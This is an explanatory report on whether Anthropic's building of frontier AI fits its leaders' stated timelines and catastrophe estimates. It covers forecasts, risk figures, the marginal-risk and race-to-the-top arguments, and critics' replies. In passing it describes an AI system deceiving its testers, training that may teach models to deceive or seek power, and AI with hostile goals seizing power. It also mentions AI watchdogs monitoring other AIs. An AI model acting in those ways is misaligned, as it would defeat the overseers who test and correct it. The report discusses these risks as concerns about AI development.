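# Whether Anthropic's conduct fits its stated AI timelines and risk estimates

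## What Anthropic has said about timing, risk and its reasons for building AI

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of language models. It is one of a small group of frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at least partly over the risks of the technology and the way OpenAI was operating, according to ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be*. One of them, Dario Amodei, is Anthropic's chief executive.

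Anthropic has told the US government to prepare for AI on a par with Nobel laureates within about two years. Its chief executive sees a sizeable chance of catastrophe, and the company has written that nobody knows how to make very powerful systems reliably behave well. Critics ask why people who believe this keep building AI. Staff and allies answer that only a company at the frontier can lower the risk. Much of the dispute depends on exact wording, because the forecasts differ in strength between documents, and some are official positions while others are one person's opinion.

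### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and uses "powerful AI" instead. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 on his personal website, gave it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
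- It has every interface open to a person working remotely, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
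- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarizes all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The last two properties justify the comparison to a population.

Anthropic used a shorter definition when it advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on a national AI plan. Its submission, dated 6 March 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and a blog post summarising it both list four properties, where Amodei listed six. Two of the requirements are also weaker. The system has to match Nobel winners but need not exceed them, and it has to be able to use a computer's interfaces, but not better than the best humans. Both lists omit the millions of copies and the superhuman speed, although the submission does include the phrase about a country of geniuses. A single system that did a laureate's intellectual work could therefore meet Anthropic's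 definition without meeting Amodei's.

### The forecasts

Anthropic was already making forecasts about AI in March 2023, in *Core views on AI safety*, a statement of its strategy. Amodei returned to the subject twice in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January) discusses the risks of powerful AI, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) discusses what governments should do.

| Date | Source | Wording |
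|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic, company statement | "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within a decade |
| October 2024 | Amodei, personal essay | "could come as early as 2026", with "ways it could take much longer" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the White House | "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, company blog post | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
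| January 2026 | Amodei, personal essay | "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" |
| June 2026 | Amodei, personal essay | "we are likely to get" it if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |

The scaling laws in the last row describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. The 2023 estimate rested on the same idea. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used in training had grown about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, and perhaps another 50-fold by 2023. It expected roughly a 1,000-fold increase over the following five years. Many of its staff felt that an increase of that size could bring human-level performance on most tasks, a judgment the company acknowledged was informed intuition.

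Anthropic's submission and its blog post of March 2025 give different forecasts. The submission, the text officials received, named late 2026 as the earliest plausible date. The blog post treated late 2026 as an expected date and narrowed "2027" to "early 2027". Anthropic credited the blog forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but in that essay, published five months earlier, Amodei had mentioned 2026 only as an early possibility and then set the question of timing aside. The company had turned its chief executive's hedged opinion into a firm forecast of its own.

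On the first page of the submission, however, Anthropic wrote without qualification that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration". That administration's term ends in January 2029, so the submission as a whole describes the technology as possible from late 2026 and certain by the start of 2029.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, expresses different levels of confidence in different places. He warned that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", yet he also saw a strong chance that powerful AI would come very soon. Near the start, he argued that if the exponential trend continues, AI will surpass people at nearly every task within a few years at most. He called the trend uncertain but pointed to its ten-year record. He also said that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that within one to two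 years one generation of models might be building the next on its own, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In a later passage on jobs, he suspected that powerful AI was much less than five years away.

By June 2026, Amodei had moved from saying powerful AI "could" arrive to calling it "likely", on the condition that the scaling laws hold for two more years. To use invented numbers, if the scaling laws have an 80% chance of holding that long, and powerful AI has a 75% chance of following if they do, the forecast comes to 60%, plus any chance of getting there by another route. Although his wording grew firmer between October 2024 and June 2026, the earliest date in his range moved from 2026 to about the middle of 2027.

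Reporters have tended to leave out Amodei's hedges. Semafor wrote in March 2025 that he "expects" powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the next year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), covering his January essay, described his "strong belief" that the world would face a country of geniuses within a year or two. By contrast, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had written "could" and not "probably will be". He worried that Amodei was less careful elsewhere, and that people would remember a failed prediction if powerful AI had not arrived by the end of 2027.

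To "expect" something by a date ordinarily means to think it more likely than not. "Could emerge as soon as" gives only the earliest plausible date, and it fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 50%. Mowshowitz, for example, put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 between 1% and 10%, and agreed that nobody could rule it out. He could have accepted the submission's sentence about late 2026, but not the blog post's. If powerful AI has not appeared by the middle of 2027, the blog post's forecast will have been wrong, but the submission's claim that it "could" emerge will not have been disproved.

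The two claims also call for different preparations. A company that expects powerful AI by early 2027 has to plan for that date, so its safeguards must be ready by then and a safety project due in 2030 is late. If the company thinks only that powerful AI could arrive by then, it has reason to take precautions and watch for signs of it, but not necessarily to plan as though it will.

The size of the possible harm narrows this gap, since even a 10% chance of a catastrophe is enough to justify action. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023. It thought rapid progress was more likely than not, but said that even if this view was biased, the possibility was plausible enough to demand very serious effort from companies and governments. Amodei has set a higher bar for the most drastic government measures. In January 2026 he saw a decent chance that they would one day be justified, but only with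 "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

### The odds of catastrophe

In July 2023 a Fortune journalist asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well, but with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). In the same interview he placed existential risk, the threat to humanity's survival, at the far end of AI's exponential growth and advised people not to panic about it yet. "Go wrong" is broader than extinction, and he gave no date by which it might happen.

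Amodei gave his better-known estimate at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked him for his p(doom), AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

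Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than what Amodei said. Other outlets interpreted him in their own ways. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean threats to societal systems, existential risks, misuse and runaway outcomes, while Windows Central wrote of "AI dooming us all".

The nearest thing to a list in Amodei's own words came four months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined a country of geniuses appearing around 2027 and named five worries:

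- The AI might have hostile goals of its own, which he calls autonomy risk.
- Terrorists or other rogue actors might use it to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
- It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it behaved peacefully.
- The speed of change might itself destabilise the world.

Several of these would leave most people alive, so the 25% is best read as a risk estimate for a wide set of bad outcomes. Amodei's probability of extinction can be no higher than that and may be much lower. The two percentages also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed or mediocre future, so they look like a round answer given on stage rather than a calculated one. For the same reason, the increase from "10% or 20%" is weak evidence that he had grown more worried, and Axios noted that he had used the 25% figure before.

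Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. His number is lower than Amodei's, but it concerns a far worse outcome and has a time limit, so nobody can tell from the figures alone which man is more pessimistic. Axios also noted that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a level of risk at which almost nobody would board a plane.

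These are personal estimates. *Core Views*, Anthropic's official statement, gave no probability of catastrophe. It said that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and that the results could be catastrophic. Amodei rejects the label "doomer". He wrote in 2024 that he concentrates on the risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity, and in 2026 he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

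Even so, his tone on the risks has sharpened. In June 2026 he wrote that they were "clearly here", citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model. He thought that biological risks might soon follow and that serious autonomy risks might come soon after. The essay is semi-official. It is on Amodei's own website, but Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models along with it.

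### The founding case for building at the frontier

Amodei described the thinking behind Anthropic's founding in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said OpenAI's leaders generally shared the founders' view that larger models would keep getting more capable. But the founders also concluded that such a significant technology had to be built well, and that this would be hard because developers "grow" these models more than they build them.

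*Core Views*, published on 8 March 2023, made this a company position and named two dangers. The first is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Once systems are more competent than human experts, people may be unable to spot their mistakes, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second is that rapid progress could disrupt employment and the balance of power between nations, and set off races in which companies or states deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated rather than the ones it hoped for.

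Anthropic's argument for building such systems itself is that safety research requires them. It held that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback guided by written principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will also require large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers have to retrain a system and examine its internals. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, later made the same argument to the US Senate in nearly the same words.

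Anthropic acknowledged that safety research at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said too much caution would leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. As evidence that it took the first risk seriously, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It also said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

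In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI seems inevitable because market forces drive it, whereas the risks are not predetermined and "our actions can greatly change their likelihood". He offered this as a reason for talking more about risks than benefits. It also supports the case for founding Anthropic, because if AI development is inevitable, a company that abstains gives up its influence over how it happens.

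How much good that influence can do depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In 2023, Anthropic outlined three scenarios for how hard it might be, without guessing which was right.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. The main remaining problems are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. Anthropic's choices matter less in this scenario because catastrophic safety failures are unlikely whatever it does.

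In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. It expected its research to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control or dictate values to a system much more intellectually capable than themselves. Anthropic concluded that in this case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". It said its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could stop the development of dangerous AI. For a "near-pessimistic" case, it mentioned directing collective effort towards safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". The "we" in these passages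 most naturally means humanity. Anthropic did not say whether it would stop its own work first, or alone.

The worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes every test could be safe or could be deceiving its testers. Anthropic therefore wrote that developers should always assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not. It did not say what evidence would be sufficient. It promised public commitments to build models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, and it issued the first version later in 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy.

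## The argument that words and conduct conflict, and the main replies

Critics of Anthropic set its warnings beside its business and see a contradiction. Their argument is about what the company's leaders believe, so it does not require those beliefs to be true. In full it has five premises:

1. Anthropic's leaders believe that powerful AI is near.
2. They believe that alignment is unsolved for systems much more capable than people.
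3. They believe that catastrophe is fairly likely: Amodei says 25% for a wide set of bad outcomes, Hubinger over 10% for extinction.
4. Anthropic builds more capable models at full speed.
5. A responsible company whose leaders held these beliefs would slow down.

If all five premises hold, either Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly and has a duty to slow down, or its leaders do not really believe what they say. Critics seldom state premise 5, which is the one Anthropic's defenders mostly attack.

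Jacob Coxon concludes that there is a duty to slow down. He researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes him as saying that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that neither company is acting responsibly. The columnist Parmy Olson asks about the same conflict in the headline of her article, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026).

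The computer scientist Cal Newport also wants the companies to stop, although he rejects premise 1 as a claim about the world. He argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. A day earlier, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he objected to AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks the companies could drop these agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue. He concludes that money does not explain the work, and guesses that the motive is a "technological salvation ideology", the belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. On this account, Anthropic's leaders mean their warnings, but this ideology drives them rather than caution.

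Some of Newport's readers concluded that the companies do not mean what they say. One suggested in the comments that developers let the fears spread because they make the technology look revolutionary. Another thought the big labs wanted regulation to keep smaller competitors out. A third replied that the cost of building such models already does that.

In a milder version, the leaders are honest but more hopeful than premises 2 and 3 make them sound. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei says this openly. His 25% estimate would then include the chance that the world makes bad choices, and he would expect much better odds if everyone chose well.

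### Marginal risk and the race to the top

The main reply to premise 5 is that a company should base its decision on marginal risk, meaning how much the risk would change if it left the field, rather than on total risk, however large. An officer can think that a war has a 25% chance of ending in disaster and also think that his resignation would make disaster more likely.

Holden Karnofsky has defended this reply at length. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He made concessions that critics could use in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that he would like AI to move more slowly, and that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development and then demand a strong safety case before going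 further.

Karnofsky thinks that most of the people building AI do not share his worries. He says Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the others might relax a little with one competitor gone, Karnofsky said he expected some slowdown, mostly because fewer people would be working on capabilities. He thought that even if everyone in the world who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, and the effect on balance would be bad. Amodei had made the same argument in January 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who read him as affirming the race because others would go ahead regardless.

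Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company at the frontier can do things others cannot. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, and it can observe how the most capable models behave and tell the world. If being responsible helps it recruit, competitors have to become more responsible too.

Amodei calls this last process the race to the top and says it led to the founding of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that November, Amodei (2026) explains that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and let market-like forces spread them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much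 more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is Amodei's own account, and he does not name the practices. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise the practice whether or not it mattered to them. Competitors may then overrate how much the practice matters.

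Karnofsky's examples are easier to check. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, and Constitutional AI, both of which have spread through the industry. He acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that some people think they spread because they make products more useful, and that it is contentious whether they have made AI safer. If those people are right, a race to the top would work best for practices that also increase sales and worst for slowing down, which loses a company sales and, by Karnofsky's own account, recruits.

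Amodei writes that a leading company can pull the others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers the "top" that Anthropic offers badly inadequate, and so not worth the acceleration. He adds that a company can race to the top from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works, though less strongly.

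### An invented example

Simple arithmetic shows what the marginal-risk reply has to establish. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that without Anthropic at the frontier, the risk of catastrophe is *b* = 30%. With Anthropic there, the risk is

*s·a* + (1 − *s*)(*b* − *i*) + *c*

where

- *s* = 40% is the chance that Anthropic leads when powerful AI arrives,
- *a* = 20% is the risk if it does,
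- *i* = 2 percentage points is the amount by which its good influence lowers the risk when a rival leads,
- *c* is the risk that Anthropic adds by making the whole race faster.

The first term is 0.4 × 20% = 8% and the second is 0.6 × 28% = 16.8%, so the total is 24.8% + *c*. Staying at the frontier therefore lowers the risk only if *c* is under 5.2 points. If *c* is 3 points, the risk with Anthropic is 27.8% and leaving would be a mistake. If *c* is 8 points, the risk is 32.8% and Anthropic is making the world more dangerous, even though its models are safer than anyone else's and it is improving its rivals' behaviour.

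If *c* is 3 points, people at Anthropic could truthfully say both that the chance of catastrophe is more than one in four and that they are right to continue. Premise 5 therefore fails as a general rule, but this does not show whether the real *c* is closer to 3 or to 8.

The break-even point of 5.2 has two parts. Anthropic's chance of leading in place of a more dangerous company, *s*(*b* − *a*), contributes 4 points, and its influence on rivals, (1 − *s*)*i*, contributes 1.2. Modest changes to the assumptions move it a good deal:

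| Assumptions | Largest *c* at which staying does not raise the risk |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.2 points |
| No influence on rivals (*i* = 0) | 4.0 points |
| Anthropic has only a 20% chance of leading | 3.6 points |
| Anthropic's own AI carries a 26% risk, not 20% | 2.8 points |
| Anthropic's AI is as risky as its rivals', and it has no influence | 0 |

The same formula can be applied to Mowshowitz's suggestion of racing from second place. Suppose that by following closely instead of leading, Anthropic cuts its chance of being first to 10%, its influence to 1.5 points and the added risk to 1 point. The total is then 28.65%, and following is better than leading whenever leading would add more than 3.85 points. If leading adds 4.5 points, for example, it is better than leaving, but following is better than both. A defence that compares only leading with leaving leaves out the option of following.

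### Testing the reply

Nobody can observe *a* or *c*, and the company estimating them has a lot to gain from low numbers. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that he was not exactly a neutral party. A bias of a few points would be enough to reverse the conclusion. In the example, somebody who put Anthropic's own risk at 20% when it was really 26%, and the added risk at 2 points when it was 3, would think that staying lowered the risk by 3.2 points when it actually raised it slightly.

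Anthropic's statements about alignment also bear on *a*. Hubinger wrote, in a post that Newport quotes, that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. If nobody knows how to align such a system, who builds it makes less difference to the risk of losing control. A careful company might still do better at preventing misuse or seizures of power. But the more seriously Anthropic takes premise 2, the smaller the gap between *a* and *b*, and the less speeding-up that gap can justify.

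How close depends on how the odds of success respond to safety work. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours about a model he calls the logistic success curve, which he associates with the most pessimistic researchers. In this model, improvements do almost nothing until safety work passes a critical threshold, and then the odds rise steeply. If the world is far below that threshold, a somewhat more careful company is nearly as dangerous as a careless one, and the bottom row of the table applies. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He expects many intermediate outcomes, because an AI might have somewhat wrong values without trying to take over the world.

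The reply also treats Anthropic as though it were choosing alone. Other careful developers may be reading the same arguments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two careful companies each decide whether to stay at the frontier, and that both care only about reducing the total risk:

| | Company B stays | Company B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A stays** | 33% | 34% |
| **Company A leaves** | 34% | 30% |

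In this example, if both companies stay, their rivalry speeds up the field. If only one leaves, most of that speed remains and the industry loses half of its good influence. Each company honestly and correctly calculates that leaving alone would raise the risk from 33% to 34%, so both stay, even though the risk would be 30% if both left.

One solution is for the companies to make an agreement. Another is for each to choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons as it does. Functional decision theory recommends the second approach when several decisions come from the same reasoning. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has accepted that his investment is open to fair criticism from that perspective, but he was not persuaded that the world would have been better had he refused to invest. He said that the founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere and that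 he spends his returns on AI safety.

Karnofsky accepts the moral principle for cases such as littering, where the world improves if people who think alike all hold back, but he denies that AI is such a case. He told 80,000 Hours that there is "no correlation, or very little correlation" between his decision to leave the race and other people's. In terms of the table, he thinks the bottom-right figure is too low, because careless companies would replace both careful ones.

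Wiblin replied that the argument might have been right in 2021, when the main players were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders were all fairly anxious about AI. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have had a bigger effect in earlier years, though still a moderate one, but thought the time gained would have been worth less because few people were ready to use it. This makes Anthropic's founding harder to justify, because the case for joining a race that nobody can stop is strongest when the race is already crowded, and each new company makes it more crowded.

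He also said that he would have "egg on my face" if everyone turned out to secretly wish to slow down. In December 2026, Mowshowitz titled one section of his review "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". That stated wish makes the claim of "very little correlation" harder to defend for the companies closest to Anthropic. But one rival's statement does not refute Karnofsky, who had named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Chinese developers as people who did not fit the description.

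A coordinated slowdown might reduce the risk more than Anthropic's staying or leaving would on its own. Suppose a slowdown would bring the risk down to 15%, and that without one, Anthropic lowers the risk by 3 points by staying. If leaving in protest gave a 15% chance of a slowdown and staying gave none, the two choices would be about equally good. If staying gave a 10% chance, through the company's influence on governments, leaving would have to give about a 23% chance to be as good.

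A company that closed a multibillion-dollar business because it might cause human extinction would certainly get attention, and might frighten its rivals' staff into action. Karnofsky doubts that announcements achieve much. He told 80,000 Hours that he constantly tells people the situation is terrifying, and that it does not seem to have much effect. He also thinks that politicians listen to companies on some subjects, such as the economy, where charities have less to offer. However, his experience of speaking plainly is a weak test of what a shutdown would do, because closing its whole business would be a far greater sacrifice for Anthropic than talking is for him.

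Amodei also argues against stopping or pausing AI development because its benefits would be great and because authoritarian states must not build it first. The benefits could justify accepting a little more risk, but they are a weaker argument for speed than they seem. Karnofsky regards them as more or less guaranteed if the world avoids catastrophe, so he thinks a substantial delay would be worthwhile if it made catastrophe less likely. But during the delay people would die of diseases that AI could have helped cure, a harm that Amodei, who came to AI from biology, has reason to feel.

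The point about authoritarian states is mainly an argument against a pause by every American company. If Anthropic alone stepped back, OpenAI and Google would still be developing AI. The argument also doesn't require full speed, since Amodei, according to Mowshowitz, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### What continued building reveals about belief

The claim that Anthropic's leaders do not believe their own warnings is an inference from behaviour. A belief inferred in this way is a revealed belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the strength of the inference:

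odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if sincere) ÷ P(evidence if insincere)

Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and we then learn that it keeps building AI. An insincere company would certainly build. Suppose 90% of sincere companies would too, because they accept the marginal-risk reply. The odds of sincerity become 0.9 to 1, so the evidence lowers the probability only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

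If the critics are right that few sincere companies would build (say, 20%), the odds of sincerity become 0.2 to 1, and its probability falls to about 17%. The charge of insincerity therefore depends on the dispute about marginal risk. Continued building will be strong evidence of bad faith to someone who thinks the marginal-risk reply is obviously bad, but it should be almost no evidence to someone who thinks reasonable people might accept that reply, even wrongly.

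An act is stronger evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be unlikely to do it. If half of sincere companies would make a certain sacrifice and only a tenth of insincere ones would, seeing a company make it raises the odds that the company is sincere from even to 5 to 1, or about 83%. Such acts are called costly signals. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company was due to sell stock to the public. Forlini commented that this "shows he's putting his money where his mouth is". Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon means what he says but only indirect evidence about his former employers, although he spent years among them and came away thinking that their fear was real.

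It is often unclear whether a signal is costly. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers discussed whether safety-minded staff should accept shares. Refusing them removes a conflict of interest, but one commenter pointed out that a warning might be more credible from somebody with a financial interest in not giving it. That is true only if warnings lower the value of the shares. If talk of a technology powerful enough to end the world attracts investors, as Newport's suspicious reader supposed, the warning costs the shareholder nothing and is little evidence of sincerity.

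The race to the top creates a similar difficulty for Anthropic as a whole. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, that is a costly signal and also weakens premise 4. Yet he also says that responsible practices win recruits and sometimes customers. The more these practices help the business, the more readily a company that cared nothing for safety would adopt them. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. The most informative cases are those in which Anthropic took a large and lasting loss with no obvious commercial return.

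It is easy to promise to leave or stop in the future, and an insincere person could do so and never admit that the moment had come. Carlsmith has pledged to leave if his assessment of the risks or of his own impact warrants it, according to a summary of his post. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Neither man has said what evidence would change his mind.

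People can honestly believe something because it suits them, so even perfect evidence of sincerity would not show that their beliefs are correct. A chief executive could sincerely fear AI and believe that his company adds only 3 percentage points of risk when it adds 8. He would pass every test of sincerity and still be making the world more dangerous.

### Whether success needs luck

Some defenders of frontier work add that things may turn out well even if the world handles AI badly. The best-developed version of this argument is Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), written before he joined Anthropic. The title is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had argued that humanity was almost certainly doomed and should at least die "with dignity" by trying hard to survive. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped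 growing and made no surprising discoveries. "Luck could be enough", he wrote, and he thought the burden of proof lay with those who denied it.

His story begins with AI at roughly human level. Companies might train such systems without giving them ambitious goals of their own. Simple precautions might then work surprisingly well, such as AI "watchdogs" that look for faults in other AIs, or intense testing by companies that mainly want to avoid lawsuits. If most of the resulting systems were safe, they could help people contain the dangerous ones. He admitted that readers might find this vague and wishful, and that they might be right. But he thought most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example of a success.

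By 2025 he had become gloomier about how people were handling AI but more hopeful about the technology itself. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity's handling of AI deserved a score close to zero out of ten. Governments had lost interest in regulation since 2023. He was encouraged that AI had spent years passing through the range of human ability, which some writers had expected it to cross quickly. He said a few months with AI at about human level could yield millions of person-years of safety research. The programme's summary puts his odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if the world stays reckless.

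Part of the luck he hoped for in 2023 was already in doubt. He had taken comfort in how little developers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and may learn to deceive whoever gives them, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. In 2025 he saw a high chance that companies would train their models in ways that encourage them to seek power.

Karnofsky claims that luck could be enough for success, which is weaker than claiming that success requires luck. Hubinger's statement comes closer to implying the stronger claim. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one, a good outcome on its present course depends partly on the problem being easier than it might be.

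Amodei rejects this way of thinking, or one very like it. He writes that people used to imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He considers that fundamentally wrong. He repeats his 2024 view that people's actions change the odds, and says "we can make them very small" with the right choices.

Karnofsky would agree that choices matter. He wrote in *Success without dignity* that he did not mean to make anyone relax, and that extra effort is most valuable when things could go many different ways. He and Amodei differ over how much choices can achieve. Anthropic cannot change which of its three scenarios of 2023 is true; it can only find out and act accordingly. So Amodei's position also involves something like luck, except that the outcome is already fixed and nobody knows what it is. His statement that the right choices can make the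 risks very small is true in the optimistic and intermediate scenarios, but in the pessimistic one the only right choice is not to build.

One commenter on *Success without dignity* thought that even assuming favorable odds was too optimistic. The commenter wrote that the inventors of revolutionary technologies have hardly ever shown much foresight about the consequences, citing social media and the food industry, and that a good future would need an unusual improvement in how people control technology, which avoiding catastrophe would not by itself provide.

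The luck argument answers people who think that failure is certain and effort pointless, but it is much weaker against critics who want Anthropic to slow down. If alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easy for Anthropic's rivals as well, so the advantage of having Anthropic in front will shrink. The harm done by a faster race will shrink too, and the luck argument does not establish which is larger.

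Uncertainty about how hard the problem is gives a reason to go more slowly, because people can use the time to learn more before they commit themselves. Needing luck would favour speed only if delay made good luck less likely, for instance if careless companies overtook careful ones or if today's relatively safe training methods were replaced by less safe ones. Karnofsky takes the danger of careless companies overtaking careful ones seriously, so he does not want Anthropic to stop alone. But he told 80,000 Hours that the world was taking "way more risk than we should", and that a general slowdown would be more useful now than ten years earlier, when hardly anyone would have used the time.

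## The early-2027 forecast compared with spending and investor documents

An outsider can use revealed belief to test premise 1, the claim that Anthropic's leaders think powerful AI is near. If they believe this, they have reason to buy all the computing power they can and to expect enormous revenue. In early 2026, the company's purchases and revenue projections looked modest beside its forecast. Comparing them requires a version of the forecast precise enough to check.

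### Greenblatt's milestones

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, supplied one in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Because Anthropic had written both "expect" and "could", he assumed that it meant a probability of about 50%. He then translated "powerful AI" into three abilities:

- It can carry out AI research and development with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would.
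- In most scientific fields, it can do nearly all the research that a given company's staff could do remotely.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027.

To test the forecast before its deadline, he worked out what should happen in the meantime if Anthropic was right. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, and compressed its schedule to about 60% so that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027. The speeds below are for research engineers, who write and run the code for AI experiments.

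| Date | What Greenblatt thought the forecast implied |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work as if 1.8 times faster. AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day. |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times faster. AI completes most two-week tasks. |
| September 2026 | About 5 times faster. AI completes most tasks that take many months. |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering. |
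| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development. |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists. |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to roughly match the March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times faster and AI completing tasks nearly a day long. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

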